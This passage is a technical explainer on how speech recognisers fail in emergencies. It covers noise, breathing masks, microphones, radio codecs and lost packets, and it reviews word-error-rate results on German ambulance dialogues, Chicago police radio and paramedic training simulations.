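# Speech recognition in emergencies: how noise and lost network connections make voice assistants fail

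## How speech recognition works and what emergency services use it for

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, called a recogniser, turns recorded or live speech into text. A voice assistant uses a recogniser, then works out what the speaker wants and answers or acts. For the steps after recognition, most current assistants use a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Phone assistants, dictation programs and automatic captions depend on speech recognition, and emergency services now use it, mainly in call centres and ambulances.

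Emergencies cause two problems for speech recognition software. Sirens, engines, crowds and radio links degrade the sound before it reaches the recogniser, which then gets words wrong or adds words that nobody said. Many recognisers also run as cloud services in remote data centres, so they stop working when a storm or an overloaded network cuts the connection. This section follows one spoken order, "give one milligram of adrenaline intravenously", to show where each problem occurs. Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025) use a nearly identical order in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* to show the danger. If a recogniser replaces "intravenously" with "intramuscularly", the written order is to inject the drug into a muscle instead of a vein.

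### From the microphone to the form

A microphone turns the sound of the paramedic's voice into a varying voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second. Each measurement is called a sample. Whisper, a family of recognisers that OpenAI released in 2022 and that several medical systems have since built on, uses 16,000 samples a second (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). A three-second order therefore becomes a list of 48,000 numbers.

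Those numbers are hard to use directly because speech sounds differ mainly in their mix of frequencies. Whisper's software therefore cuts the audio into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, each starting 10 milliseconds after the one before, and measures the energy in 80 frequency bands within each window. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. The result is a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The three-second order becomes about 300 columns of 80 values. The "s" in "intravenously" shows up as energy in the high bands, while a vowel's energy is concentrated lower down. A siren adds its own energy to the spectrogram, so the recogniser receives the siren and the speech combined.

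An encoder, which is a neural network, then converts the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). Each vector describes the sound at one moment, taking into account the sound before and after it. Whisper's encoder produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio, or 150 for the order. A decoder turns the vectors into text, usually as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments, so if the speaker pauses after the order, speech fills only a tenth of the segment. Radford and colleagues also trained Whisper on segments without speech, for which the correct output is a marker meaning that nobody spoke.

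In many emergency systems, the text then goes to a language model that fills in a form. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a system for patient calls in which the model enters a value of the right type in each field of a template or leaves the field empty. Given the adrenaline order, a model would enter the drug, dose and route but leave the allergies field blank because nobody mentioned any. *A Pipeline for Automating Emergency Medicine Documentation Using LLMs* (Moser, Bender and Sariyar, 2025) describes a version for German ambulance dialogues. The software retrieves the passages most likely to matter, and a language model then extracts diagnoses, drugs and vital signs. For medication, it scored between 86% and 100% on F1, a measure that combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of true items that the software finds. But the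 dialogues were synthetic and already in writing, so the scores don't reflect speech recognition errors. If a recogniser wrongly produced "intramuscularly" in a well-formed sentence, the model would probably enter it as the route.

A voice assistant follows the same path up to the transcript. It then produces a reply, which a further program may read aloud.

### Counting errors and measuring noise

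The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A tester lines up the transcript with a correct reference text and counts the fewest changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted (missing) words, I the number of inserted (extra) words, and N the number of words actually spoken. The adrenaline order has six words, so a single error of any kind gives a word error rate of 1/6, or about 17%.

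| Transcript | Errors | WER | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| give one milligram of adrenalin intravenously | 1 substitution | 17% | None: a spelling variant |
| give one milligram of adrenaline intramuscularly | 1 substitution | 17% | Drug goes into a muscle |
| give one milligram of adrenaline | 1 deletion | 17% | Route is missing |
| give 1 mg of adrenaline intravenously | 2 substitutions | 33% | None: same order, written differently |

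The last row shows why testers standardise spelling, numbers and punctuation before they count errors. Radford and colleagues found that doing so cut WER by up to half on some test sets. Two published figures may therefore differ only because the testers standardised the text differently.

WER can also exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. If it transcribes the order perfectly and then repeats "intravenously" seven more times, its WER is 7/6, or 117%. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, report that Whisper got stuck in a loop and its WER on one recording passed 2,000%. A few such failures can dominate an average. Systems with similar averages can also make different errors. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports two dictation systems at 8.3% and 8.2%, one of which left out more words while the other added more.

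Because WER gives "adrenalin" and "intramuscularly" the same weight, Moser and colleagues also calculate a medical word error rate (mWER), which counts only mistakes in medical terms. They compiled the terms from official lists of diagnoses, procedures and drugs. This measure is closer to what matters in a patient record, but it leaves out everyday phrases such as "no pulse" and includes a word for the route of a drug only if the word closely resembles an entry in one of the lists.

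Noise has its own scale. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (P_speech / P_noise)

At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 3 dB it has about twice the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Moser and colleagues tested recognisers from +18 dB, where the speech has about 63 times the power of the noise, down to −2 dB, where the noise has about 1.6 times the power of the speech.

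### Recognisers that follow the sound and recognisers that write

The encoder has produced 150 vectors for six words, and nothing in them marks where one word stops and the next begins. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, classifies recognisers by how they match the text to the sound. The matching method matters in an emergency because it affects the kind of mistakes a recogniser makes.

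Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) keeps the text tied closely to the audio. For every encoder vector, the recogniser outputs one letter (or word piece) or a "blank". It then merges repeats and removes the blanks. In the survey's example, the sequence s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank becomes "see". The blank in the middle keeps the two e's apart, just as it would the two l's in "milligram". Many sequences give the same word, so the probability of a text is the sum over all of them:

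P(text | audio) = Σ over alignments of Π P(aₜ | hₜ)

In this formula, hₜ is the encoder's vector at moment t, and aₜ is the letter or blank output at that moment. Each probability depends on the encoded sound and not on the letters already chosen, so a CTC recogniser can output misspellings such as "intravenusly". Engineers often add a separate language model to correct them.

A transducer also moves through the audio step by step, but it includes a small network that takes account of the text so far. At each step it outputs any letters or word pieces that are due, then a blank to move to the next step. It can start transcribing before the recording ends, and *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a dominant design for live transcription.

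Whisper works differently. Its decoder generates the text one token at a time, and each token depends on the whole audio segment and on everything already generated:

P(text | audio) = Π P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, audio)

Radford and colleagues call this an "audio-conditional language model". After "one milligram of adrenaline", both "intravenously" and "intramuscularly" are likely from the text alone, so the model needs the audio to choose between them. Newer audio language models feed the encoder's output into a large language model already trained on written text. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) describes dividing the work so that the encoder identifies the sounds and the language model uses context to resolve what is still unclear.

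This knowledge of language mostly helps when the audio is clear. When the audio is weak, this kind of decoder can still produce a fluent sentence, which *NLE* (2026) warns may be plausible but wrong. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 26,000 short recordings of American speakers by silencing 30% of each recording in scattered chunks, much as a bad connection might. The smallest Whisper model they tried inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops that repeated the same phrase. A CTC recogniser with no language model hardly ever looped, and most of the words it inserted were phonetic garble. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which uses a large language model, inserted only 1,353 words with few repeats, so writing word by word does not necessarily make a recogniser loop.

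The CTC recogniser, whose errors tend to be garbled, was also less accurate on the same damaged recordings. Its word error rate was 58.9%, against 36.8% for the largest Whisper model and 33.9% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Part of that gap probably comes from training data, since the CTC model had learned from 960 hours of transcribed speech and Whisper from 680,000. Still, the comparison suggests that recognisers that get more words right in bad conditions also tend to make errors that are harder for a reader to notice.

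Both CTC recognisers and transducers can hallucinate, or invent fluent text, but the transducer did so more often in one test. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran one recogniser of each type on clipped, echoing and interrupted audio, then selected the transcripts that shared no run of four words with the reference transcript. A language model used as a judge classified 1 of 185 such transcripts from the CTC recogniser and 8 of 116 from the transducer as hallucinations. Most of the rest were ordinary mistakes in short sentences. However, one transducer transcript turned a remark about birds that look like a dinosaur into one about "her" and "a diamond sword".

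### What emergency services use it for

Emergency services most often start by using speech recognition on emergency calls. A recogniser transcribes the caller's speech during the call, and a translation model can translate the text into the call-taker's language. In *Survey*, Carey (2026) reports that 42% of emergency call centres in one US survey were using, piloting or evaluating AI, and that staff named transcription, translation and non-emergency calls as the best places to begin. Motorola Solutions (2026), a large supplier of police and fire radios, advertises live translation and information for responders before dispatch. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes a regional centre that plans to introduce the technology in phases. Such products often run in the cloud, which Peluso (2026), in *Reimagining 911*, presents as part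 of their appeal for overburdened centres. The caller's phone does none of the recognition, but the centre needs a working connection to the provider.

Some software analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, and every missed case delays instructions for chest compressions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a system in Copenhagen in which one neural network transcribes the call and a classifier then predicts from the transcript whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. The system gives the dispatcher no reasons for its prediction. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies of AI in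 medical dispatch since 2021. Cardiac arrest was the most studied condition, though only five of the studies applied speech recognition to call audio. This software can run on a server in the dispatch centre or in the cloud, because the audio has already reached the centre.

Speech recognition appeals to ambulance crews mainly because it lets them keep records without using their hands. Hedderson, Courtney and colleagues (2026), in *Canadian Paramedic User Requirements for Speech Recognition-Aided Documentation*, describe treating a patient and documenting the treatment as competing tasks. Woo, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Complete and Resilient Documentation for Operational Medical Environments Leveraging Mobile Hands-free Technology*, built a wearable system for US military medics. Its software detects speech, reduces the noise, transcribes the words, looks up the medical terms and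 enters them on a standard casualty card. The software runs on a small battery-powered computer that the medic carries, and only the finished card has to be sent wirelessly to the field hospital, so losing the connection delays the record but doesn't stop the transcription.

Other ambulance systems need a network connection from the start. Moser and colleagues compared recognisers including recapp, a commercial Swiss product they accessed through an online interface, and Vosk, an open-source program that works offline. Whisper can run online or offline, because OpenAI published the model for anyone to download. Privacy is another reason to process speech locally, since a cloud service receives the patient's details along with the audio.

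Dispatch centres can also use a recogniser to turn radio traffic into a searchable, timestamped log, which helps a supervisor who joins an incident late or an investigator who reviews it afterwards. The recogniser usually runs at the centre or in the cloud. By the time speech reaches it, the radio or phone has compressed the speech with a voice codec, which removes some of the original sound.

Spoken help for responders is the least established use. A firefighter might ask an assistant about a chemical, or a paramedic might check a dose for a child. *DispatchMAS* (2025) mentions experimental wearable assistants that combine speech with camera images and body measurements. The large language models behind such assistants usually run in the cloud, so a question spoken into a microphone in the noisiest part of the scene must then cross whatever mobile network still works there.

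## What noise, masks, microphones and radios do to speech

When a paramedic says "give one milligram of adrenaline intravenously", noise and echoes at the scene mix with the voice, which may be raised, or muffled by a mask. The microphone captures part of this mixture, and a radio or phone compresses it for transmission before it reaches the recogniser.

### Noise and echoes at the scene

Noise hides consonants before it hides vowels. Consonants such as "f", "t" and "s" are shorter and weaker than vowels, and the faintest are weaker by 20 dB or more. Much of the energy in these consonants lies above about 3,000 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). As noise rises, a listener can still follow the vowels and rhythm of a sentence after losing the sounds that separate "fed" from "shed".

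The type of noise also affects which speech sounds disappear first. Engines and pumps make steady noise, usually strongest at low frequencies, where it overlaps with the pitch of the voice and the lower part of the vowels. A spraying hose hisses across the whole speech range, including the high frequencies of "s" and "f". The sound of sirens and alarms is concentrated in narrower bands, and a siren's changing pitch covers different parts of the speech from moment to moment. Other voices are especially hard to remove because they have the same frequencies and rhythm as the speaker's. A recogniser may also transcribe a bystander's words as part of the order.

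Engineers at the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) measure this damage with the modified rhyme test, which mostly tests consonants. A listener hears "Please select the word bed" and picks from six similar words, such as "bed", "led" and "fed". Guessing gives one right answer in six, so the score corrects for it:

intelligibility = 6/5 × (share correct − 1/6)

Voran and Catellier (2017), in *Intelligibility Robustness of Five Speech Codec Modes in Frame-Erasure and Background-Noise Environments*, mixed speech with coffee-shop noise, including music and moving talkers, and played it to online listeners, who chose each word from a list of six. The scores are corrected for guessing, so a listener who is right half the time scores 40%. Scores averaged about 94% at an SNR of 20 dB, 78% at 5 dB, 61% at 0 dB and between 35% and 39% at −5 dB. These SNRs cover the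 range in which Moser and colleagues tested recognisers on ambulance dialogues. However, the scores are for human listeners, and a recogniser has no list of six words to choose from.

Reverberation adds delayed copies of speech to the original sound. Engineers measure reverberation by the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. In *DroneAudioset*, Gupta, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) measured fade times of 1.34 seconds in a small conference room and 0.83 and 1.3 seconds in two halls. At 1.3 seconds, reflected sound fades by about 5 dB in a tenth of a second, so the tail of a loud vowel can cover the weak consonant that follows it.

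### Raised voices and breathing masks

In loud surroundings, people involuntarily talk louder and at a higher pitch, lengthen their vowels and put more energy into the higher frequencies. This is called the Lombard effect, after the French doctor Étienne Lombard, who described it in 1911. These changes help listeners hear the speech over the noise, but they also make the voice less like the calm speech that makes up most training data. Fear and exertion can also make a speaker's pitch unsteady and cause breaths in the middle of phrases.

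Many noise tests leave out the Lombard effect, the way people's voices change when they talk in noise, because they add noise to speech recorded in a quiet room. Atkinson and Catellier (2008), in *Intelligibility of Selected Radio Systems in the Presence of Fireground Noise*, played speech at 100 decibels, about as loud as radio users talk in heavy noise. But the talkers had recorded it in quiet surroundings, so it lacked the other features of a raised voice. *Normalise or condition?* (2026), a study of spoken commands to drones, notes that its artificial mixtures also lack the Lombard effect. Such tests may underestimate how well a raised voice can be heard over noise and overestimate how well a recogniser handles raised voices.

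Voran and Catellier summarise earlier NTIA tests of speech degraded by radio systems. As the speech got worse, listeners' ability to understand the words fell faster than their ability to detect acted urgency. A dispatcher may therefore hear that a firefighter is in trouble without catching the message, whereas a plain transcript would convey neither.

Firefighters often have to speak through the mask of a breathing apparatus. To test its effect, Atkinson and Catellier put a mask on a dummy head with a loudspeaker in its mouth and held a radio microphone 2.5 centimetres from the mask's voice port. The mask weakened frequencies between 1,500 and 3,000 Hz, which matter for telling words apart. Even without background noise, it lowered the 30 listeners' average score from 88% to 78% over an analog radio, and from 83% to 52% and 80% to 59% over two digital radios. Near a rotary saw, listeners'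 average scores were below 10% over every radio, even with a voice amplifier on the mask.

*Silent Speech Interfaces in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes sensors that pick up speech from muscle signals or vibrations in the body instead of from sound in the air. It names people who wear breathing apparatus and hazmat suits as likely users.

### What the microphone captures

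In open air, speech weakens by about 6 dB each time the distance from the mouth doubles, while the noise around the speaker stays roughly the same. Moving a microphone from 2.5 centimetres in front of the lips to 25 centimetres away, perhaps on the chest, weakens the speech it picks up by about 20 dB, enough to turn an SNR of 10 dB into −10 dB.

A microphone close to a shouting mouth has the opposite problem. The converter that turns its voltage into numbers can record values only up to a limit, and it flattens any peak above that. This flattening, called clipping, adds frequencies that were not in the voice. The guidance that Atkinson and Catellier followed for digital radios sets the average speech level 25 dB below the limit. A shout 20 dB louder than expected leaves only 5 dB, and speech peaks rise more than 5 dB above the average, so they are clipped.

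Microphones and their electronics also differ in the frequencies they pass on. *A Smart-Glasses for Emergency Medical Services via Multimodal Multitask Learning* (Jin, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2025) had five people read 50 descriptions of patients' symptoms into a desktop microphone and Google Glass, a small head-worn computer. For speech recorded on both at the same time, Whisper-tiny, the smallest Whisper model, had a word error rate of 13.9% with the desktop microphone and 31.5% with Google Glass.

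Jin and colleagues attribute the extra errors to an 8 kHz (8,000 Hz) cutoff in Google Glass, and their spectrograms show missing high frequencies. If 8 kHz is the highest sound frequency the device records, the cutoff can't explain the errors. A digital recording holds frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so Whisper, which uses 16,000 samples a second, gets nothing above 8,000 Hz from any microphone. If 8 kHz is instead the sampling rate of Google Glass, its recordings stop at 4,000 Hz and lose much of every "s", which is a more plausible cause. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of bandwidth from the effects of the microphones' position, sensitivity and built-in processing. Still, changing the device more than doubled the errors while the speakers, words and recogniser stayed the same.

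A microphone on a rescue drone is close to the rotors and far from the person. Gupta and colleagues fixed two drones to a frame and played speech, screams, crying and knocking from a loudspeaker one to nine metres away. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from −2.5 dB down to −57.2 dB, at which the rotor noise has about 500,000 times the power of the sound from the loudspeaker. Microphones below the drone did worst because the rotors blow air onto them.

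At such levels, researchers have mostly studied easier tasks than transcription. Gupta and colleagues built their recordings for software that detects whether a person is present. *Normalise or condition?* covers ten command words at SNRs down to −15 dB. In *Egonoise Resilient Source Localization and Speech Enhancement for Drones*, Wu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) used six microphones to focus on sound from the speaker's direction and a neural network to reduce the remaining noise. Their method outperformed four other enhancement methods at SNRs as low as −30 dB, but a recogniser might still be unable to transcribe a trapped person's sentences from the cleaner audio.

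### How radios and phones compress speech

A traditional phone call carries only frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, so it loses most of the energy of an "s". Uncompressed phone speech, at 8,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample, takes 128,000 bits a second. Project 25 (P25) is the US digital standard for police and fire radios. In the NTIA tests, its voice codec used 4,400 bits a second for the speech and 2,800 more for correcting transmission errors.

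A codec saves that much data by sending a description of the voice, which the receiver uses to build new sound. The adaptive multi-rate (AMR) codec, common in mobile phones, sends settings for a filter that imitates the throat and mouth, plus a code for the sound that drives the filter. The P25 codec divides the sound into frequency bands and describes each one. Both methods rely on the regular patterns of speech. When a saw is running next to the speaker, the encoder describes the saw and the voice together as if they were speech. The description of the voice may then be wrong, and the receiver can't correct it without a copy of the original sound.

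The 2008 test by Atkinson and Catellier shows how this adds to the damage from noise and masks. The test used the personal alarms that sound when a firefighter is incapacitated or needs help, and the alarm that warns a mask wearer that air is running low. The signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) do not include the effect of the mask, which reduced the signal by about a further 9 dB.

| Conditions | SNR | Analog radio | P25, original codec | P25, enhanced codec |
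|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, no mask | – | 88% | 83% | 80% |
| Fire engine pump, no mask | 4 dB | 44% | 34% | 47% |
| Quiet, mask | – | 78% | 52% | 59% |
| Two personal alarms, mask | −2 dB | 58% | 15% | 21% |
| Low-air alarm, mask | 15 dB | 16% | 6% | 12% |
| Fire hose, mask | 9 dB | 11% | 7% | 8% |
| Chainsaw, mask | 5 dB | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Rotary saw, mask | 4 dB | 5% | 2% | 0% |

In quiet conditions without a mask, the digital radios scored 5 to 8 percentage points below the analog one. The gap was 19 to 26 points with a mask, and 38 to 43 points with a mask and two personal alarms. Near saws and hoses, hardly anything was intelligible over any radio. SNR is a limited measure because the frequencies and timing of a noise matter as well as its power. In the table, the low-air alarm harmed analog speech far more at 15 dB than the personal alarms did at −2 dB.

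Later codecs did better. *Intelligibility of the Adaptive Multi-Rate Speech Coder in Emergency-Response Environments* (Atkinson, Voran and Catellier, 2012) tested the AMR codec because the United States was planning a mobile broadband network for its emergency services. Fifteen first responders heard four systems in seven environments. The researchers excluded four combinations because of a faulty amplifier, which left 26,900 trials. The median intelligibility score was about 77% in quiet conditions and 17% with a mask and chainsaw noise.

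At 12,200 bits a second, speech sent through the AMR codec was at least as intelligible as speech sent through an updated P25 codec in every environment where Atkinson and colleagues could compare them. It was also more intelligible than analog radio near a chainsaw, though not in a nightclub. At 7,400 bits a second, a rate a phone network might use when the signal is poor, it was less intelligible than analog radio near the chainsaw too. Speech can therefore become harder to understand when the network comes under strain.

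The P25 codec in that test still trailed analog radio in nightclub and chainsaw noise. Updated P25 radios did better than analog ones in noise in a follow-up study, Atkinson and Catellier's *Intelligibility of Analog FM and Updated P25 Radio Systems* (2013), according to *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (Janak, Dozier and colleagues, 2025). The poor digital scores of 2008 therefore don't describe every later radio. In 2015, NTIA tested 28 codec settings with 36 listeners and found that intelligibility depended strongly on the noise, the data rate and the range of frequencies the codec carried.

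### Bit errors and lost packets

A weak or crowded radio link damages compressed speech, and a dropped connection stops it entirely. Interference can flip bits, and a busy network can delay or lose data packets. Codecs divide speech into frames, typically 20 milliseconds long, and the receiver has to estimate any frame that is missing.

Voran and Catellier removed up to 30% of the frames from fairly clean speech. Scores fell from about 94% with no loss to between 89% and 92% with 10% of the frames missing, and to between 70% and 75% with 30% missing. The average gap also grew, from four frames at the lowest loss rate to nine, or 180 milliseconds, at the highest. For ordinary codec settings, losing 10% of the frames did about as much harm as coffee-shop noise at 12 dB, and losing 30% did about as much as noise at 3 dB.

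The position of a gap also affects intelligibility. When Voran and Catellier placed the gaps on the consonants that distinguished the test words, scores were 3 to 9 percentage points lower than with random gaps of similar length. Two codec settings that sent backup data for some frames could tolerate about 3 to 4 percentage points more loss for the same intelligibility, but the receiver had to wait for three more frames, or 60 milliseconds.

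Janak and colleagues measured the effect of bit errors on recognisers, which they wanted to use as stand-ins for human listeners. They made 60 recordings in which a synthetic voice read out a licence plate in the NATO alphabet ("alfa", "bravo" and so on). They encoded each one with a P25 codec or with wideband AMR, which carries higher frequencies than a phone call, and then damaged the data with bursts of bit errors. Twenty-nine online workers typed the plates they heard. A program then sent the same audio to Whisper and to Google's cloud recogniser, and matched each transcribed word to the most similar word in the NATO alphabet. It scored each answer by the number of characters that had to change:

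score = 1 − (character changes needed / length of the longer plate)

A six-character plate with one wrong character thus scores 83%. Without bit errors, the large Whisper model showed no statistically significant difference from the human listeners with either codec. With bit errors, people did better than every recogniser, and their lead was largest for long bursts of errors. Google's recogniser, which the team used without its options for special vocabulary, did worse than people in every condition.

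People did better with wideband AMR throughout. Whisper did better with P25 when there were no errors or only short bursts, and better with wideband AMR when the bursts were longer. Emergency services therefore can't assume that the codec people understand best is also best for a recogniser. Real traffic is probably harder for recognisers than this test, which had no background noise and a limited set of possible words.

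### Recognisers on real police radio

*Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) tested recognisers on 62,080 Chicago police radio transmissions, totalling 46.2 hours of speech. Human transcribers struggled with the same audio, marking a stretch as unintelligible in about 13% of the transmissions. When the researchers compared professional transcripts with other people's transcripts of the same recordings, the median word error rate was 25.9%.

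Without extra training, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 50.8%. The best of the other ready-made recognisers, a type of transducer, had a rate of 47.5%. For comparison, the previous large Whisper model had error rates of 2.7% on clear read speech, 25.5% on a noisy test set and 36.4% on meetings with several speakers, according to figures cited in the study.

The recognisers also failed in different ways. On the researchers' development recordings, Whisper large-v3 inserted 14 extra words for every 100 spoken and left out 11. Ready-made CTC recognisers inserted only 4 to 6 but left out 17 to 22. Whisper's most common substitutions included "twenty" for "two" and "sixty" for "six". Some of these probably come from formatting, since software that spells out numbers can turn "22" into "twenty two" when the officer said "two two". Real recognition errors would be serious because officers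 use numbers to give addresses and identify patrol units.

The researchers then trained one of the CTC recognisers on 33 hours of the police recordings. Its word error rate fell from 53.8% to 27.0% on the development recordings and was 27.3% on the final test. This is close to the disagreement among human transcribers, although the people heard long recordings and the recogniser heard only one transmission at a time. The rate was only 30% to 31% in two parts of the city that the researchers had left out of the training data. The audio was the same before and after training, so about half of the original errors came from the recogniser's unfamiliarity with police radio rather than from speech that noise or the radio had destroyed.

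## How many words recognisers get wrong in emergency conditions

Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 50.8% on Chicago police radio, but those recordings combined noise, radio compression, police vocabulary and hurried speech. To measure the effect of noise alone, Moser and colleagues kept the words and voices in German ambulance dialogues the same and changed only the noise.

### German ambulance dialogues in four kinds of noise

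The test used 99 written dialogues, averaging about 1,670 words each, based on MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymised critical care records. A text-to-speech program read them aloud in several German voices. Moser and colleagues then mixed each recording separately with four background noises. "Talking" was indoor chatter, as in a restaurant or a home, and "outside traffic" was roadside noise. "Inside crowded" came from large enclosed public spaces such as train stations, and "inside ambulance" combined engine noise, road vibration and sirens. They used each noise at five levels, from an SNR of 18 dB down to −2 dB, which gave 1,980 recordings. Six recognisers transcribed all of them, producing 11,880 transcripts.

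Five of the six recognisers derive from Whisper, and the sixth is Vosk, the offline program. Large and Medium are standard Whisper sizes, and Turbo is a faster version of Large with 4 decoder layers instead of 32. The commercial product recapp adds training on several thousand hours of Swiss and standard German, while RescueSpeech adds training on only about 1.6 hours of German rescue dialogues.

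To separate the effects, Moser and colleagues fitted a regression model that adds them together:

WER = baseline + effect of recogniser + effect of noise type + effect of noise level

The baseline is recapp in traffic noise at 18 dB. The table shows how many percentage points each change from that baseline adds.

| Change from the baseline | Added WER | Added mWER |
|---|---|---|
| SNR of 13 dB | 0.4 | 0.4 |
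| SNR of 8 dB | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| SNR of 3 dB | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| SNR of −2 dB | 19.6 | 16.7 |
| Talking | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Inside ambulance | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Inside crowded | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Whisper Turbo | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Whisper Medium | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Whisper Large | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Vosk | 15.6 | 8.3 |
| RescueSpeech | 51.8 | 34.4 |

A dialogue of 1,670 words gains about 100 errors at 3 dB and about 330 at −2 dB. Every 5 dB of extra noise multiplies the added errors by three to four and a half, so the figures from Moser and colleagues look more like a steadily steepening curve than the critical tipping point they describe at 3 dB. *SQuTR* (2026), a test of searching documents by spoken question, reports a similar pattern, with stable results down to 10 dB and a sharp drop at 0 dB, but it tested no level in between.

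These figures are differences, so they don't give the share of words that a recogniser would get wrong at a real scene. They are also averages, so the model adds the same 7.9 points for crowded-station noise at every noise level, although faint noise probably does almost no harm and loud noise does much more. For Whisper Turbo in a crowded station at −2 dB, the effects add up to 30.1 points above the baseline, and the true figure is probably higher.

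At −2 dB, the error rate for medical terms (mWER) rose by 16.7 points, nearly as much as the 19.6-point rise for all words (WER). Whisper Medium made fewer errors overall than Whisper Large but slightly more in medical terms, so a service that compared only WER would pick the model that is worse at recognising drugs and diagnoses. RescueSpeech came last on both measures despite its specialised training. Moser and colleagues attribute its poor results mainly to the small amount of speech it was trained on.

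The kind of error depended on the noise. In the crowded setting, the recognisers changed "intravenous" to "intranasal", which means into the nose, and "oxygen mask" to "oxygen mass". The talking noise mostly caused changes such as "patient" to "the patient". The recognisers actually made the "intranasal" error, whereas the "intramuscularly" error was an invented example.

### A meaning score that misses a changed drug route

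Moser and colleagues also measured semantic similarity, which is meant to capture whether a transcript keeps the meaning of the original even if the wording differs. A language model turns each transcript into a vector of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

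similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the vector for the correct text and b the vector for the recogniser's transcript. Identical texts score 1.

This score fell by only 0.041 at −2 dB and by 0.021 in crowded noise, where "intravenous" became "intranasal". Moser and colleagues conclude that the core meaning survived better than the wording. That is probably true of the general topic, since a dialogue about a heart attack keeps its topic even if every drug in it has the wrong route. But they calculated the score over whole dialogues, and one changed word among 1,670 has almost no effect on the direction of the vector. Words for drug routes also appear in similar sentences, so a language model tends to represent them as similar.

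The similarity score is insensitive to word errors. RescueSpeech's WER was 51.8 points higher than recapp's, but its similarity score was only 0.080 lower. A supplier could therefore advertise a high similarity score for a recogniser that gets too many words wrong to be suitable for any ambulance service.

Comparing short phrases instead of whole dialogues helps, but it can still miss serious errors. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Automatic Speech Recognition Technology in Emergency Medicine Settings* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared phrases of a few words and accepted any pair with a similarity of at least 0.8. "Diarrhea for the past two days" and "diarrhea for the past few days" scored above 0.9, so the transcript counted as correct. That tolerance is reasonable for the history of an illness but would be dangerous for a dose such as "two milligrams", so testers need to check doses,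 routes and drug names word for word.

### Why background talk did so little harm

The talking noise added only 0.7 points to the WER compared with traffic, although other voices are usually among the hardest noises for a recogniser. This would be good news if it held in practice, because 70% to 75% of Swiss emergencies outside hospital happen in private homes, according to dispatch statistics cited by Moser and colleagues.

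They suggest that the density of the noise matters more than its resemblance to speech. Their talking noise was sporadic, while the station noise was spread more evenly across time and frequency. This fits their use of each recording's average power to set the levels, because bursts of noise leave gaps where the speech is clear, unlike continuous noise of the same average power.

The synthetic voices may also have helped. A text-to-speech voice is even and carefully pronounced, so it stands out from a murmuring crowd more than a breathless paramedic's voice might. However, Moser and colleagues point out that synthetic speech could also make the test harder, because it lacks the natural rhythm of the recordings used to train recognisers. They didn't repeat the test with human voices, so the size and direction of this effect are unknown.

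Restaurant chatter is a mild form of competing speech, since few of its words are clear enough to transcribe. But if a relative is shouting next to the patient, the relative's words can end up in the patient's record.

Another test found that loud babble from many talkers can considerably reduce accuracy. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares systems that pass a Whisper transcript to a language model with audio language models that answer directly from the sound. At 0 dB, the main Whisper-based system lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on tasks such as judging whether a remark is positive or negative. On two of the tasks, the direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points. The effect in the German test may have been small partly because most of its recognisers derive from Whisper, which handles babble fairly well.

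The crowded-setting test, by contrast, may understate the errors. Moser and colleagues added noise from echoing public spaces to synthetic voices that had no echo, but in a real station the paramedic's voice would echo too. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) measures the effect of echo alone by adding room echoes to clearly read English. Echoes raised the WER by 2.31 percentage points for Whisper large-v3 and by 15.50 for the smallest Whisper model.

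### Ambulance crews in training simulations

Simulated emergencies with human crews include much of what synthetic dialogues lack. Luo and colleagues used 40 recordings of working ambulance staff treating child mannequins in a mobile laboratory set up like the back of an ambulance. In the three scenarios, the patients were a 15-month-old with seizures, a 1-month-old with low blood sugar and a 4-year-old who had swallowed clonidine, a blood pressure drug. In each recording, a single microphone picked up four to eight people, often talking at the same time and with a distraught parent in the background.

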